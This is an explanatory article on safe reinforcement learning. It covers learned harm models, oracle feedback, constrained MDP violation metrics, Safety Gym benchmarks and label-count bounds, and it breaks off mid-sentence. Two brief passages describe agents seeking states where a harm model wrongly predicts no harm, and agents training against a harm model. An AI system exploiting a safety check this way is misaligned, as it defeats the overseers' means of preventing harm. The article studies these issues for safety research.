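# How much data safe reinforcement learning needs to avoid harm

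## What is a learned model of harm, and why is data for it scarce?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, shifts towards those that earned more. Researchers have used it to master Go and Atari games and to control robot arms. Outside a game, some errors break things or hurt people. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn with few or no harmful errors by using past records, a person's judgement, or an explicit limit on the damage it may do.

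*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses the example of a robot that learns to vacuum a house. It should clean as much floor as it can in a given time without rolling off the staircase, running over electrical cords or vacuuming up the owner's possessions. These prohibitions are easy to state in words but hard to write as a formula over camera images, so the robot has to learn them, most directly by making mistakes such as falling down the stairs.

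### From rewards to costs

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the robot is in a state, which in practice is what its sensors register, such as its position, the furniture and the edge ahead. It picks an action, such as rolling forward or stopping. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives a number, such as one point per clean tile. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, or episode. The goal of standard reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The agent usually starts without knowing the transition rule and has to learn what its actions do.

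The simplest way to account for safety is to subtract points for harm. Suppose the robot loses 100 points for crushing a cable, and the cable lies between it and 150 dirty tiles worth a point each. The robot gains 50 points overall by crushing the cable and cleaning the tiles, so a competent agent will do it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this among the reasons why penalties rarely give guarantees. A designer can also set the penalty at the wrong scale, or the agent's estimates can be poor in situations it has rarely encountered.

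A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Besides the reward it has a cost function, which assigns a number to the harm in each state and action. In the version that *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, R(τ) is the sum of rewards along a trajectory τ, C(τ) is the sum of costs, and κ is a limit. The agent looks for the policy that solves

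maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

where E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces. No quantity of clean tiles can now buy a policy whose expected cost is over the limit.

The constraint is on the average cost, though. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the run, a limit of κ = 0.01 permits one run in a hundred to end in a fall. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process with a maximum temperature, where a policy can satisfy the CMDP and still occasionally overheat the plant. Other papers can mean something much stricter by "safe". Bennett and colleagues require every action to be safe, including those the agent takes while it is still learning.

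One common way of solving a CMDP still uses a penalty, but the designer sets only the cost limit and the algorithm finds the penalty's weight. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) analyses an algorithm of this kind. Stated in terms of costs, the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the adjustable weight. After each round, the algorithm compares the policy's expected cost with the limit, raises λ if the cost is too high, lowers it if the cost is below the limit, and solves the problem again.

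### What a harm model does

All of this requires a cost function, which somebody has to supply. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that this is hard for driving, where the function would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking and account for every other vehicle and pedestrian in the scene. It is harder still because the cost depends on context. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, give the example of a car leaving its lane, which may be fine at low speed to get around an obstacle but not at high speed on a clear road. A fixed penalty per second outside the lane can't capture that difference, though a human observer can still tell an acceptable drive from an unacceptable one.

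A harm model is a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts whether the action is harmful in that state, or how harmful it is. It has no standard name in the literature and may be called a safety function, cost function, safety critic or violation estimator.

One use of a harm model is to check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. If the robot proposes to roll forward and the model classifies the move as harmful, a safety layer (often called a shield) substitutes another action, such as stopping. A miss, which is a harmful action that the model classifies as safe, is worse here than a false alarm, because a miss sends the robot down the stairs and a false alarm only leaves a patch of carpet dirty.

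A warning also has to come early enough to act on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two models that predict when a robot will fall. The older model's safety score drops sharply just before the fall, which leaves the safety layer little time to intervene, while the newer model's score declines more gradually. The paper also finds that training labels based on time thresholds are delicate, because shifting a threshold changes which states count as safe and which as ambiguous or unsafe, and this changes the boundary the model learns. What a model learns to treat as harm therefore depends partly on how its designers chose to define it.

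A harm model can also be used only during training, by subtracting its predictions from the reward. This has the same weakness as any fixed penalty, and it also gives the agent an incentive to reach states where the model wrongly predicts no harm. The remaining use is to supply the missing cost in a CMDP. Chirra and colleagues do this by alternating between two stages. In the first, the agent runs its current policy and an evaluator judges some of the resulting trajectories. In the second, a classifier learns from those judgements, and its output serves as the cost in the next round of constrained training.

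### How an oracle can answer

The judgements come from an oracle, a source of correct or nearly correct judgements about harm that can answer only a limited number of questions. The oracle is usually a person. Each answer is a label, and some labels give much more information than others.

The simplest label is a yes or no about one action in one state. Suppose that rolling forward is safe beyond some unknown distance from the stairs, and the owner has said "harmful" at 10 centimetres and "safe" at 50. The model still can't tell where between those distances rolling forward becomes safe. If the owner had instead rated the danger with a number, and the danger fell steadily with distance, the model could fit a line through a few answers and estimate where the danger ends, even if the numbers were noisy. In an illustration by Bennett and colleagues, which assumes a linear safety function, numeric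 answers leave a far smaller region of uncertainty than binary ones.

Numeric feedback would be better if people could give it reliably, but Chirra and colleagues cite evidence that people are less consistent with it than with binary feedback. Both groups therefore build their methods on yes-or-no feedback. Numeric costs make more sense when they come from an instrument, such as a thermometer in a reactor.

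Labeling a whole trajectory saves the oracle effort because one label covers hundreds of steps, but it does not show which step was at fault. In an example from Low and colleagues, an observer finds a run acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, so the first violation lies between steps 21 and 40. Chirra and colleagues handle this by cutting trajectories into segments, labeling a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state, and giving every state its segment's label. Unsafe states are then always labeled correctly, but safe states near them are often labeled unsafe. If the robot crosses the landing 30 times in segments marked unsafe and 20 times in segments marked safe, the model will class the landing as unsafe, though only the stairs beyond it are. With enough data the errors are all false alarms, which are better than missed hazards, but only labels on single steps are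 guaranteed to remove them.

An oracle can also answer by demonstrating what it would do in the agent's current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call such an oracle a mentor in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The agent learns one action it can take, but not whether the other actions are harmful. Demonstrations are also hard to obtain when the teacher and the learner have different bodies, as Chirra and colleagues note of robot arms.

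Finally, a person can watch the agent live and step in before a harmful action takes effect. Each intervention prevents the harm and labels the action as harmful. But the person has to pay attention to every action, including the thousands that need no correction, and a robot that acts in real time may not be able to wait for a response. Bennett and colleagues rule this out for their robot and instead let it question the oracle between episodes.

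### Three budgets

A method for learning about harm can be limited by the number of interactions with the environment, the number of oracle labels, or the number of harms its users will tolerate. In a small artificial task, Bennett and colleagues ran their agent for 7,000 episodes. It asked for labels on about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions. A standard algorithm learned a similarly good policy without labels, but took many unsafe actions while learning. Which was more efficient depends on how harmful an unsafe action is, so the number of episodes alone is not enough to compare them.

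The clean record also depended on prior knowledge. The agent started with a set of candidate safety rules that included the true one, and with one policy known to be safe. For a cleaning robot, that policy could be to stay still.

One kind of data can partly replace another. Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that samples the next state for any state and action the algorithm chooses, so collecting data does no real harm. How well this works depends on how realistic the simulator is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Simulating the Unseen*, a paper on crash prediction, that traffic simulators tend to vary physical conditions independently, so dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility rarely appear in realistic form. Labels, however, do not remove the need for interactions. The oracle in Bennett and colleagues' set-up can judge only states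 the agent has already observed, because nobody can list in advance every image a camera might take.

### Why the records contain so little harm

Existing logs are an alternative to new trials, but they may contain few examples of harm. The human or automated policy that produced a log is called its behaviour policy, and for a dangerous task that policy was probably careful. If an owner steers the vacuum cleaner well by remote control for a year, the log will contain thousands of hours of cleaning and no falls.

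Driving provides the best figures. According to Li and colleagues, the United States had 1.26 road deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles in 2023, and a large study of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars captured only 1,000 to 2,000 crashes, mostly minor, over millions of miles. Very safe drivers produce even less crash data. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. It says its cars had 47 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a reduction of 94%. That implies about three such crashes in the whole record, far too few to train a model of serious crashes.

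Liu and Feng explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that as a system becomes safer, the events it needs to learn from become rarer, and further improvement gets harder. In driving, they say, ordinary data often outnumbers safety-critical data by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for imbalanced data work at ratios below about a thousand to one. At one critical example per million, only about one in a thousand training batches of 1,000 examples contains a critical one. Under simplifying assumptions (chiefly that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to what the network has to learn), Liu and Feng prove that the variance of each training update is then at least a million times what it would be if the update used only the critical examples. Part of the problem is therefore that ordinary examples dilute the critical ones. Discarding uninformative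 data helps with that, but not with having only three crashes on record.

Near misses are the natural substitute for crashes. The University of Michigan's *Near miss driving data can expedite AV algorithm training* (2026) reports that they occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, and that training on both works better than training on crashes alone. But a near miss is a less certain label than a crash. A standard measure is time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. Li and colleagues report no agreement on what value between about 1 and 2.5 seconds signals danger, and many encounters below 1.5 seconds end without incident. Another option is to generate artificial accidents, but the survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that the generators may keep producing a narrow subset of the possible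 accidents.

What remains is to go out and collect more harm, and that is the thing the harm model was supposed to prevent.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

However clever an agent is, it cannot always explore carefully enough to do without outside information, as a small example shows. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes an MDP with three states and two actions. The agent starts in the first state. One action takes it to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other takes it to Hell, where it receives no reward. It can never leave either state. The agent knows all of this except which action is which, and both possibilities are equally likely.

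Computation cannot help the agent, because its only evidence arrives after it acts, when it is too late to use. Regret is how much less the agent achieved than a reference policy, here the best one, would have. Over T steps, the agent's regret is 0 if it guesses right and T if it guesses wrong, so every algorithm has an expected regret of at least T/2. Longer experience does not shrink the average loss per step here, although it does in ordinary learning problems. An option to stay put would let the agent avoid Hell, but only by giving up Heaven.

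Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the problem does not arise. Typically, they assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can try everything at least once and still recover. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that agents built on this assumption fall into traps if there are any. Another approach is to redefine success as doing as well as possible from the agent's current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this definition, an agent in Hell counts as a success, since no action there is better than any other.

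If neither move is acceptable, the missing information has to come from outside, either as prior knowledge (a known constraint, or a policy already known to be safe) or as help from an oracle during learning. Very little information may be enough. In Heaven or Hell, one correct label on either action cuts the expected regret from T/2 to zero. So does one record of an earlier agent that tried either action, although trying it may have ruined that agent. Accuracy also matters, because an oracle that is wrong one time in ten still leaves an expected regret of T/10, which grows for as long as the agent runs.

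## How is sample efficiency measured when mistakes do damage?

In most of reinforcement learning, an algorithm is efficient if it learns a good policy from few interactions. This standard doesn't account for the damage some interactions do, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning use several other measures. These measures often conflict, so readers need to know which one a paper used to interpret its claim that an algorithm is "efficient" or "safe".

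Let R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π in one episode and C(π) its expected total cost. The cost limit is still κ, and π* is the policy with the highest expected reward among those within the limit. The agent runs K episodes, using policy π_k in episode k.

### Samples and labels

The standard definition of sample complexity comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm has to get close to the right answer most of the time. For a CMDP, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, define it as the number of samples an algorithm needs to produce a policy π̂ such that

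P[R(π̂) ≥ R(π*) − ε and C(π̂) ≤ κ + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With the earlier limit of one fall in a hundred runs (κ = 0.01), ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy that falls in no more than 1.5% of runs. The final policy can therefore exceed the limit by up to 50% and still meet the requirement.

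The bigger omission is what happens while the agent is learning, before it reaches its final policy. A sample in which the robot falls downstairs counts the same as one in which it crosses an empty floor. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues want few samples partly because agents violate constraints while learning, but fewer samples mean fewer harms only if the samples are about equally dangerous. One of their algorithms tries every action in every state equally often, so the robot would drive off the stairs as often as it drives across the carpet. They acknowledge that this may be unsafe, and offer a second algorithm that learns by running policies instead.

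Label complexity has the same form, with oracle answers in place of samples. If h_m is the harm model after m answers, and err(h_m) is the share of cases it misjudges, the label complexity is the smallest m for which

P[err(h_m) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Bennett and colleagues bound the numbers of episodes and labels separately, and show that the number of labels grows more slowly. This is useful when people's time is scarce, but label counts from different papers are hard to compare because a label can cover one action or, in Low and colleagues' work, a run of 1,000 steps. A low error rate can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If 1% of actions are harmful, a model that classifies every action as safe has an error rate of 1% but a miss rate of 100%.

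### Reward regret

PAC sample complexity judges the policy at the end. Regret adds up the losses along the way:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [R(π*) − R(π_k)].

Regret does count the agent's losses while it learns, but only as a total. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of an algorithm that chooses drug treatments. Ten patients who each lose 100 points of health add up to the same regret as 1,000 patients who each lose one point, though a hospital is unlikely to consider severe complications and minor side effects interchangeable.

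One remedy is to count the episodes in which the loss is greater than some ε. With ε = 10, the severe complications give a count of ten and the side effects a count of zero. But this measure ignores small losses, so an algorithm could lose nine points in every episode forever and still have a count of zero. Dann and colleagues note that many PAC algorithms behave this way, because they stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

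The two goals also conflict. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee both a finite number of errors larger than a small enough ε and an expected regret that always grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, an algorithm choosing between two treatments might, after finitely many trials, abandon the one that looks worse. There is some chance that this treatment was really the better one and had a run of bad luck, in which case every later patient gets a slightly worse treatment. To keep its expected regret low whichever treatment is better, the algorithm has to keep going back to the one that looks worse. An agent with low expected regret therefore never entirely stops experimenting, which is a problem if the experiments are dangerous.

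With high probability, Uniform-PAC bounds the number of errors of every size simultaneously. It therefore limits severe mistakes as well as small ones, and the learner's policy converges to the optimal one. The limit is not zero, though, and errors are still measured in lost reward rather than damage.

### Signed and unsigned violations

Reward regret has a further problem in a CMDP. A policy that breaks the cost limit may earn more than π*, so its regret is negative and the agent gets credit for being unsafe. For this reason papers report the cumulative constraint violation alongside regret. There are two versions:

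signed violation = Σ_k [C(π_k) − κ]

unsigned violation = Σ_k max(0, C(π_k) − κ).

Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 20. The signed violation sums the expected cost minus the limit, so its terms alternate between −10 and +10 and it is zero after any even number of episodes. The unsigned violation sums only the excess over the limit, so its terms alternate between 0 and 10. After 1,000 episodes, the agent has broken the limit 500 times, with a signed violation of 0 and an unsigned violation of 5,000. Some papers replace a negative signed total with zero, but that doesn't help because the positive and negative terms have already cancelled in the sum.

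Efroni and colleagues called this "error cancellation" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). A bound on the unsigned sum implies a bound on the signed one, but not the reverse. The usual way of solving a CMDP tends to produce something like the alternating agent, because each adjustment of the penalty weight λ can overshoot, so the policies swing back and forth across the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that the average of these policies converges to the right answer, but the individual policies need not. They add a term that damps the swings. In simple test environments, their algorithm's unsigned regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, while that of the undamped versions did not.

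The signed sum equals the total cost minus K times the limit. If every unit of cost is one broken vase, the alternating agent has broken exactly as many vases as an agent that breaks ten in every episode, and the owner may not care which agent it was. But the signed sum misleads when the limit is the point where damage begins, as with the pressure in a tank, because running the tank at half pressure one day does not undo an explosion the day before.

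The unsigned sum still has the CMDP's weakness of limiting only the expected cost. If the limit is 10, a policy whose cost averages 10 adds no violation, even if half of its runs cost 20.

A stricter requirement is that every policy the agent uses stays within the limit. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, state it as

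P[C(π_k) ≤ κ for every k] ≥ 1 − δ,

and achieve it when the agent starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe. Without such a policy they aim for "bounded" violation, which sounds like a slightly weaker version of the same promise. But here they use the signed sum, and by that formula an agent could alternate between 0 and 20 forever and remain bounded.

### When a vanishing average is not enough

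Theorists usually count an algorithm as successful if its total regret or violation grows sublinearly, so the average per step goes to zero. In a typical result, the total grows like √T over T steps. If the total is a number of harms, a million steps bring about 1,000 harms, a rate of 0.1%. Over a hundred million steps, the rate falls to 0.01%, but the number of harms rises to about 10,000.

If a harm is a scuffed skirting board, this is fine. If it is a death, the falling rate is not much comfort, and if it destroys the agent there won't be a second one to average over. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, propose a different objective for such cases. Let μ_t be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step t, given that it has avoided it until then. The probability that it gets through all T steps is the product

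μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues require the expected regret to go to zero as T grows. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of ever causing one must therefore go to zero too.

A small risk at each step adds up to a large risk over a long run, which an average doesn't show. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step has an average safety of 99.9% however long it runs, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 37%, and its chance of surviving 10,000 is less than one in 20,000. Even a risk of one in a million per step gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over a million steps. For the total risk to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, the risk per step has to fall faster than 1/T.

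This standard is strict mostly because it requires the total risk to go to zero, and less because it uses multiplication instead of addition. If the sum of the per-step risks goes to zero, the product goes to one, and the mentor-assisted algorithm meets both versions of the requirement under the same assumptions.

The objective also has two limitations. It becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, because an agent that does the same has no regret. It is also hard to use in experiments, because μ_t can't be read from a log, which shows whether a catastrophe occurred at a given step but not how likely it was. The product is therefore useful in proofs, but experimenters need something they can count.

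### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

The obvious measure is the number of unsafe events during training, Σ_t c_t, where c_t is 1 if the agent does something unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. The alternative is C(π_final), the expected cost of the policy the agent has when training ends. A buyer of the trained robot would want to know C(π_final), but it doesn't measure the damage the robot did while learning.

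OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they train. A robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box in a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. The robot incurs a cost when it enters a marked hazard or hits something it should avoid. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei score an agent on its final reward, its final cost and its cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps.

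Safety Gym counts harm during training as a rate. Ray and colleagues prefer the rate to the total because it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a very long run can average away a bad start, and that an agent whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as a steady one. This is the signed-violation problem again, because the cost rate multiplied by the length of an episode is the average cost per episode.

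The benchmark also treats harm during training as secondary. An agent whose final policy breaks the limit ranks below every agent whose final policy respects it, and the cost rate matters only among agents that respect the limit. An agent that did a lot of damage during training but finished within the limit therefore outranks one that did little damage throughout but finished slightly over it.

The choice of measure can change which algorithm looks safer, as the baselines published by Ray and colleagues show. PPO and TRPO are two standard algorithms that ignore costs, and their "Lagrangian" versions add an adjustable penalty weight. Ray and colleagues express each result as a fraction of plain PPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy had a lower violation than PPO-Lagrangian's (0.018 against 0.026), but its cost rate over training was higher (0.265 against 0.245). The margins are small and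 there were three random seeds per environment, so I would not put much weight on either ranking.

The gap between the two columns is more informative, because agents that finished almost within the limit had still incurred about a quarter as much cost per training step as an agent that ignored safety. Part of that cost was permitted, since the cost rate counts every unsafe contact and the limit allows some.

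The successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), moved further towards judging the final policy. It also added robots, tasks with camera input and tasks for several agents at once. Its main tables divide an agent's reward by plain PPO's and its cost by a limit of 25, so a cost of up to 1.00 counts as safe. On tasks with a speed limit, for example, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. The tables don't count violations during training. A separate chart shows what share of training each algorithm spent in bands from "strongly safe" to "strongly unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian spent more time at both extremes than another algorithm, CPO, which stayed closer to the limit. The chart shows swings that a cost rate would hide, but readers can't calculate the number of harms from it.

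### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Theoretical papers increasingly report the unsigned sum of violations. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) defines both the signed and unsigned sums, and bounds the unsigned one when the constraints are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. When an adversary can change the constraints, its guarantee covers only the signed sum. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first gives a guarantee for the signed sum, then modifies the algorithm so that only estimated violations above zero add to the penalty, which prevents a very safe episode from offsetting an unsafe one. With this change, both regret and unsigned violation grow roughly like √K.

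*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) plots unsigned regret and violation over the whole of training, averaged over ten runs. In its quadrotor (small drone) experiment, the new method finished with a regret of 57, against 94 and 88 for two baselines. Early in training, the baselines had lower regret but were over the cost budget, so a comparison based only on early regret would have picked the wrong method.

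The signed version is still in use, and sometimes it matters more which episodes are counted. In *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) add up signed violations and replace a negative total with zero. In each round, their algorithm runs its current policy once. It also gathers data from 2H extra runs, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Each extra run follows the previous policy up to some step and then takes an action at random. The regret and violation include only the run of the current policy. With 100 steps per episode, that is one run in 201, and the other 200 all include random actions. The paper discloses this and gives the full number of runs, but its violation bound does not limit the harm done in training.

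Work on learning from feedback tends to have the opposite gap. In their main results, Low and colleagues list the number of labeled trajectories for each task next to the trained policy's reward and cost in evaluation. On one task, in which a simulated car earns reward by circling, their method used about 4,000 labeled trajectories and reached a cost of 11.3, below the limit of 25. The table does not include violations during training, even though the agent has to carry out a trajectory before anyone can label it, so every trajectory the oracle rejects is a harm that has already happened. Bennett and colleagues reported episodes, labels and unsafe actions together, which makes their experiment a better model for such comparisons.

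### Two learners compared

Two invented learners have a cost limit of 10 per episode, where each unit of cost is one harm. The slow learner uses 300 labels and trains for 1,500 episodes, with a cost of 4 in each. The fast learner uses no labels and trains for 500 episodes, with a cost of 40 in each of the first 100 and 2 in each of the rest. Both end with equally good rewards.

| Measure | Slow learner | Fast learner | Better |
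|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes needed | 1,500 | 500 | Fast |
| Labels needed | 300 | 0 | Fast |
| Signed violation (negative totals set to zero) | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Unsigned violation | 0 | 3,000 | Slow |
| Harms in training | 6,000 | 4,800 | Fast |
| Harms per training episode | 4 | 9.6 | Slow |
| Cost of the final policy | 4 | 2 | Fast |

The fast learner causes fewer harms in training only because it stops sooner. If both learners keep running at their final rates of harm, the fast learner has caused 6,800 harms by episode 1,500 and the slow learner 6,000. The totals are equal at episode 1,900, and from then on the fast learner's total is lower.

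## How many labels does a harm model need before it can be trusted?

A developer needs labels for two purposes: to train a harm model and to check the finished one. The training count is easiest to derive when the oracle labels cases drawn at random. Theorists call this passive learning, because the learner has no say in which cases the oracle sees. (Letting it choose can save many labels, as the next section explains.)

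### Training on random cases

Suppose the developer has a finite set F of candidate harm models, and one of them is exactly right. For the vacuum cleaner, each candidate might be a different rule about speed, floor surface and distance from the stairs. The oracle labels n cases drawn independently from the situations the robot will work in, and the developer discards every candidate whose prediction differs from the oracle's label in any of these cases.

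Call a candidate bad if it misjudges more than a share ε of cases. A bad candidate agrees with one random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |F| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |F| × e^(−εn). To keep that chance below δ, the developer needs

n ≥ (ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

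The lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) give the same count up to a constant factor.

With a million candidates, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.8 + 3.0, so the model needs about 16,800 labels. A trillion candidates would raise the count only to about 30,600, and cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% would raise the original count only to about 20,700. Accuracy matters more, because making ε ten times smaller requires ten times as many labels.

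That is a problem when harm is rare, because a model can have a low overall error and still have a high miss rate. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the developer must set ε to 0.00001 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1% by limiting the overall error, which takes about 1.7 million labels.

### Infinite sets of candidates

The formula fails for infinite sets, and even a very simple set can be infinite. For example, "Rolling forward is harmful within x centimetres of the stairs" is a different rule for every value of x. Counting these rules overstates how much there is to learn, because they are so alike that a few labels eliminate most of them.

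The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, written d, is a better measure. It is the size of the largest group of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. The stair rules can label any single distance as harmful or safe, but none of them can label the nearer of two distances safe and the farther one harmful, so d = 1. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 20 sensor readings with a cutoff have d = 21. Labeling d cases in every possible way takes at least 2^d candidates, so a finite set F of candidates has a VC dimension of at most log₂|F|, as Bennett and colleagues note. For a million candidates, d is at most 19.

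*The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) solved a long-standing problem by showing that the best possible learner needs a number of labels proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Earlier guarantees also multiplied d by ln(1/ε), which is about 7 when ε = 0.001. For the 20-sensor rule with the same ε and δ as before, the new formula gives 24,000 times a constant. The formula describes how the number of labels needed grows, but a developer can't use it to calculate exactly how many to collect.

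The formula is even less help with large neural networks. Their VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need something like a billion labels at ε = 0.001. In practice, networks often learn from far fewer, because the formula has to cover the worst possible distribution of cases. But the theory gives no guarantee for such a network trained on 20,000 labels, so the developer has to test the model to find out how good it is.

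### When no candidate is right

So far, one disagreement with the oracle has been enough to eliminate a candidate. If no candidate is exactly right, every one will eventually disagree with a label, and the learner must find the one that disagrees least often. This is much harder because telling an error rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1% requires precise estimates of both, and the random error in each estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Halving the difference to be detected therefore quadruples the number of labels needed.

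*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives the optimal rates for the number of labels, which grows as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε if the set contains a correct candidate and as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² if it doesn't. If none of the million candidates is correct, applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives a bound of 2 ln(2|F|/δ)/ε², or about 35 million labels instead of 16,800. Relaxing ε to 0.01 reduces this to 350,000, compared with about 1,700 if a candidate is correct.

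The guarantee is also weaker, despite the extra labels. It now ensures only that the chosen model's error is within ε of the best candidate's, so if the best candidate misjudges 3% of cases, 35 million labels guarantee that the chosen model misjudges at most 3.1%.

Wrong answers from the oracle cause the same difficulty, because even the correct model will disagree with them. The number of labels needed again grows as 1/ε² in the worst case, but occasional random mistakes require fewer. More labels from the same owner do not correct consistent mistakes. For example, if the owner always says that it is safe to roll over a thin cable, the robot cannot learn otherwise from the owner's labels.

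The safety guarantee of Bennett and colleagues assumes that the correct rule is among the candidates, which they call a major limitation of their work. Their agent treats an action as safe only if every candidate that fits the labels so far classifies it as safe. Suppose all the candidates are rules about distance from the stairs, but the robot also slides on wet tiles. Every remaining candidate may then classify as safe an action that sends the robot over the edge. Labels can expose the problem by eliminating every candidate, but nothing ensures that this happens before the fall. A developer can make the assumption more plausible by adding candidates, which requires few extra labels in the formula above. But the candidates then give conflicting classifications for more actions, and the agent has to avoid those actions until the oracle's labels settle whether they are safe.

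### Checking a finished model

Testing avoids most of these assumptions. The developer fixes the model, draws new cases, and compares its answers with the oracle's. It doesn't matter how many candidates there were or whether any of them was correct.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A model with true failure rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, and ln(20) is about 3.

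With a single candidate, ln(1) = 0, so the training formula reduces to ln(1/δ)/ε, which is the same rule. Checking one fixed model to an error of 0.001 takes about 3,000 labels, while picking a model from a million candidates takes 16,800.

Only harmful cases can test a model's miss rate. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the developer needs about 300 harmful cases, and the model must catch all of them. If the model misses one, the developer needs about 475 harmful cases in total to support the same claim, and if it misses two, about 630. Adding a million safe cases would make the estimate of the false alarm rate very precise but would not change the bound on the miss rate. Finding 300 harmful cases can take far more work than labeling them, as later experiments show.

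Two shortcuts can make the result unreliable. The first is counting related cases as separate tests. Three hundred video frames from a single fall are closer to one test than to 300. The second is reusing the test. Suppose a developer tries 20 models on the same 300 cases, and each model really misses 1% of harms. Each has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so if their results are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The developer will want to ship that model. Allowing for 20 attempts takes about 600 cases, according to the training formula with |F| = 20.

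### Errors over a long run

Small error rates compound over many decisions, just as the survival probabilities did in the previous section. An error rate of 0.1% per decision gives a 63% chance of at least one error in 1,000 independent decisions. To hold that chance to 1%, the error rate must fall to about 0.001% per decision, a hundred times lower.

By the rule of three, showing that the error rate is below 0.001% takes about 300,000 decisions without an error. The developer could instead test whole runs and show that fewer than 1% of them contain an error. This takes 300 error-free runs, which is the same 300,000 decisions if each run has 1,000. Testing whole runs is safer because only the runs have to be independent. Errors within a run may well cluster, for instance if the sun shines into the camera for ten minutes.

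A harm model's errors lead to harm only when it misses a harmful action that the agent proposes. If the agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 decisions and the model misses 1% of those proposals, the harm rate is 0.001% per decision, and a 1,000-decision run has about a 1% chance of harm. A modestly accurate harm model can therefore be enough for an agent that rarely proposes anything dangerous. This calculation assumes that the agent's harmful proposals are no harder to detect than the harmful cases in the test, which may stop being true once the agent trains against the model.

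### Good enough for what?

The least demanding standard is that a safety layer with the model does better than no safety layer. Let p be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, m the miss rate, f the false alarm rate, D the damage from a harmful action and c the cost of a false alarm. The model is worth having if

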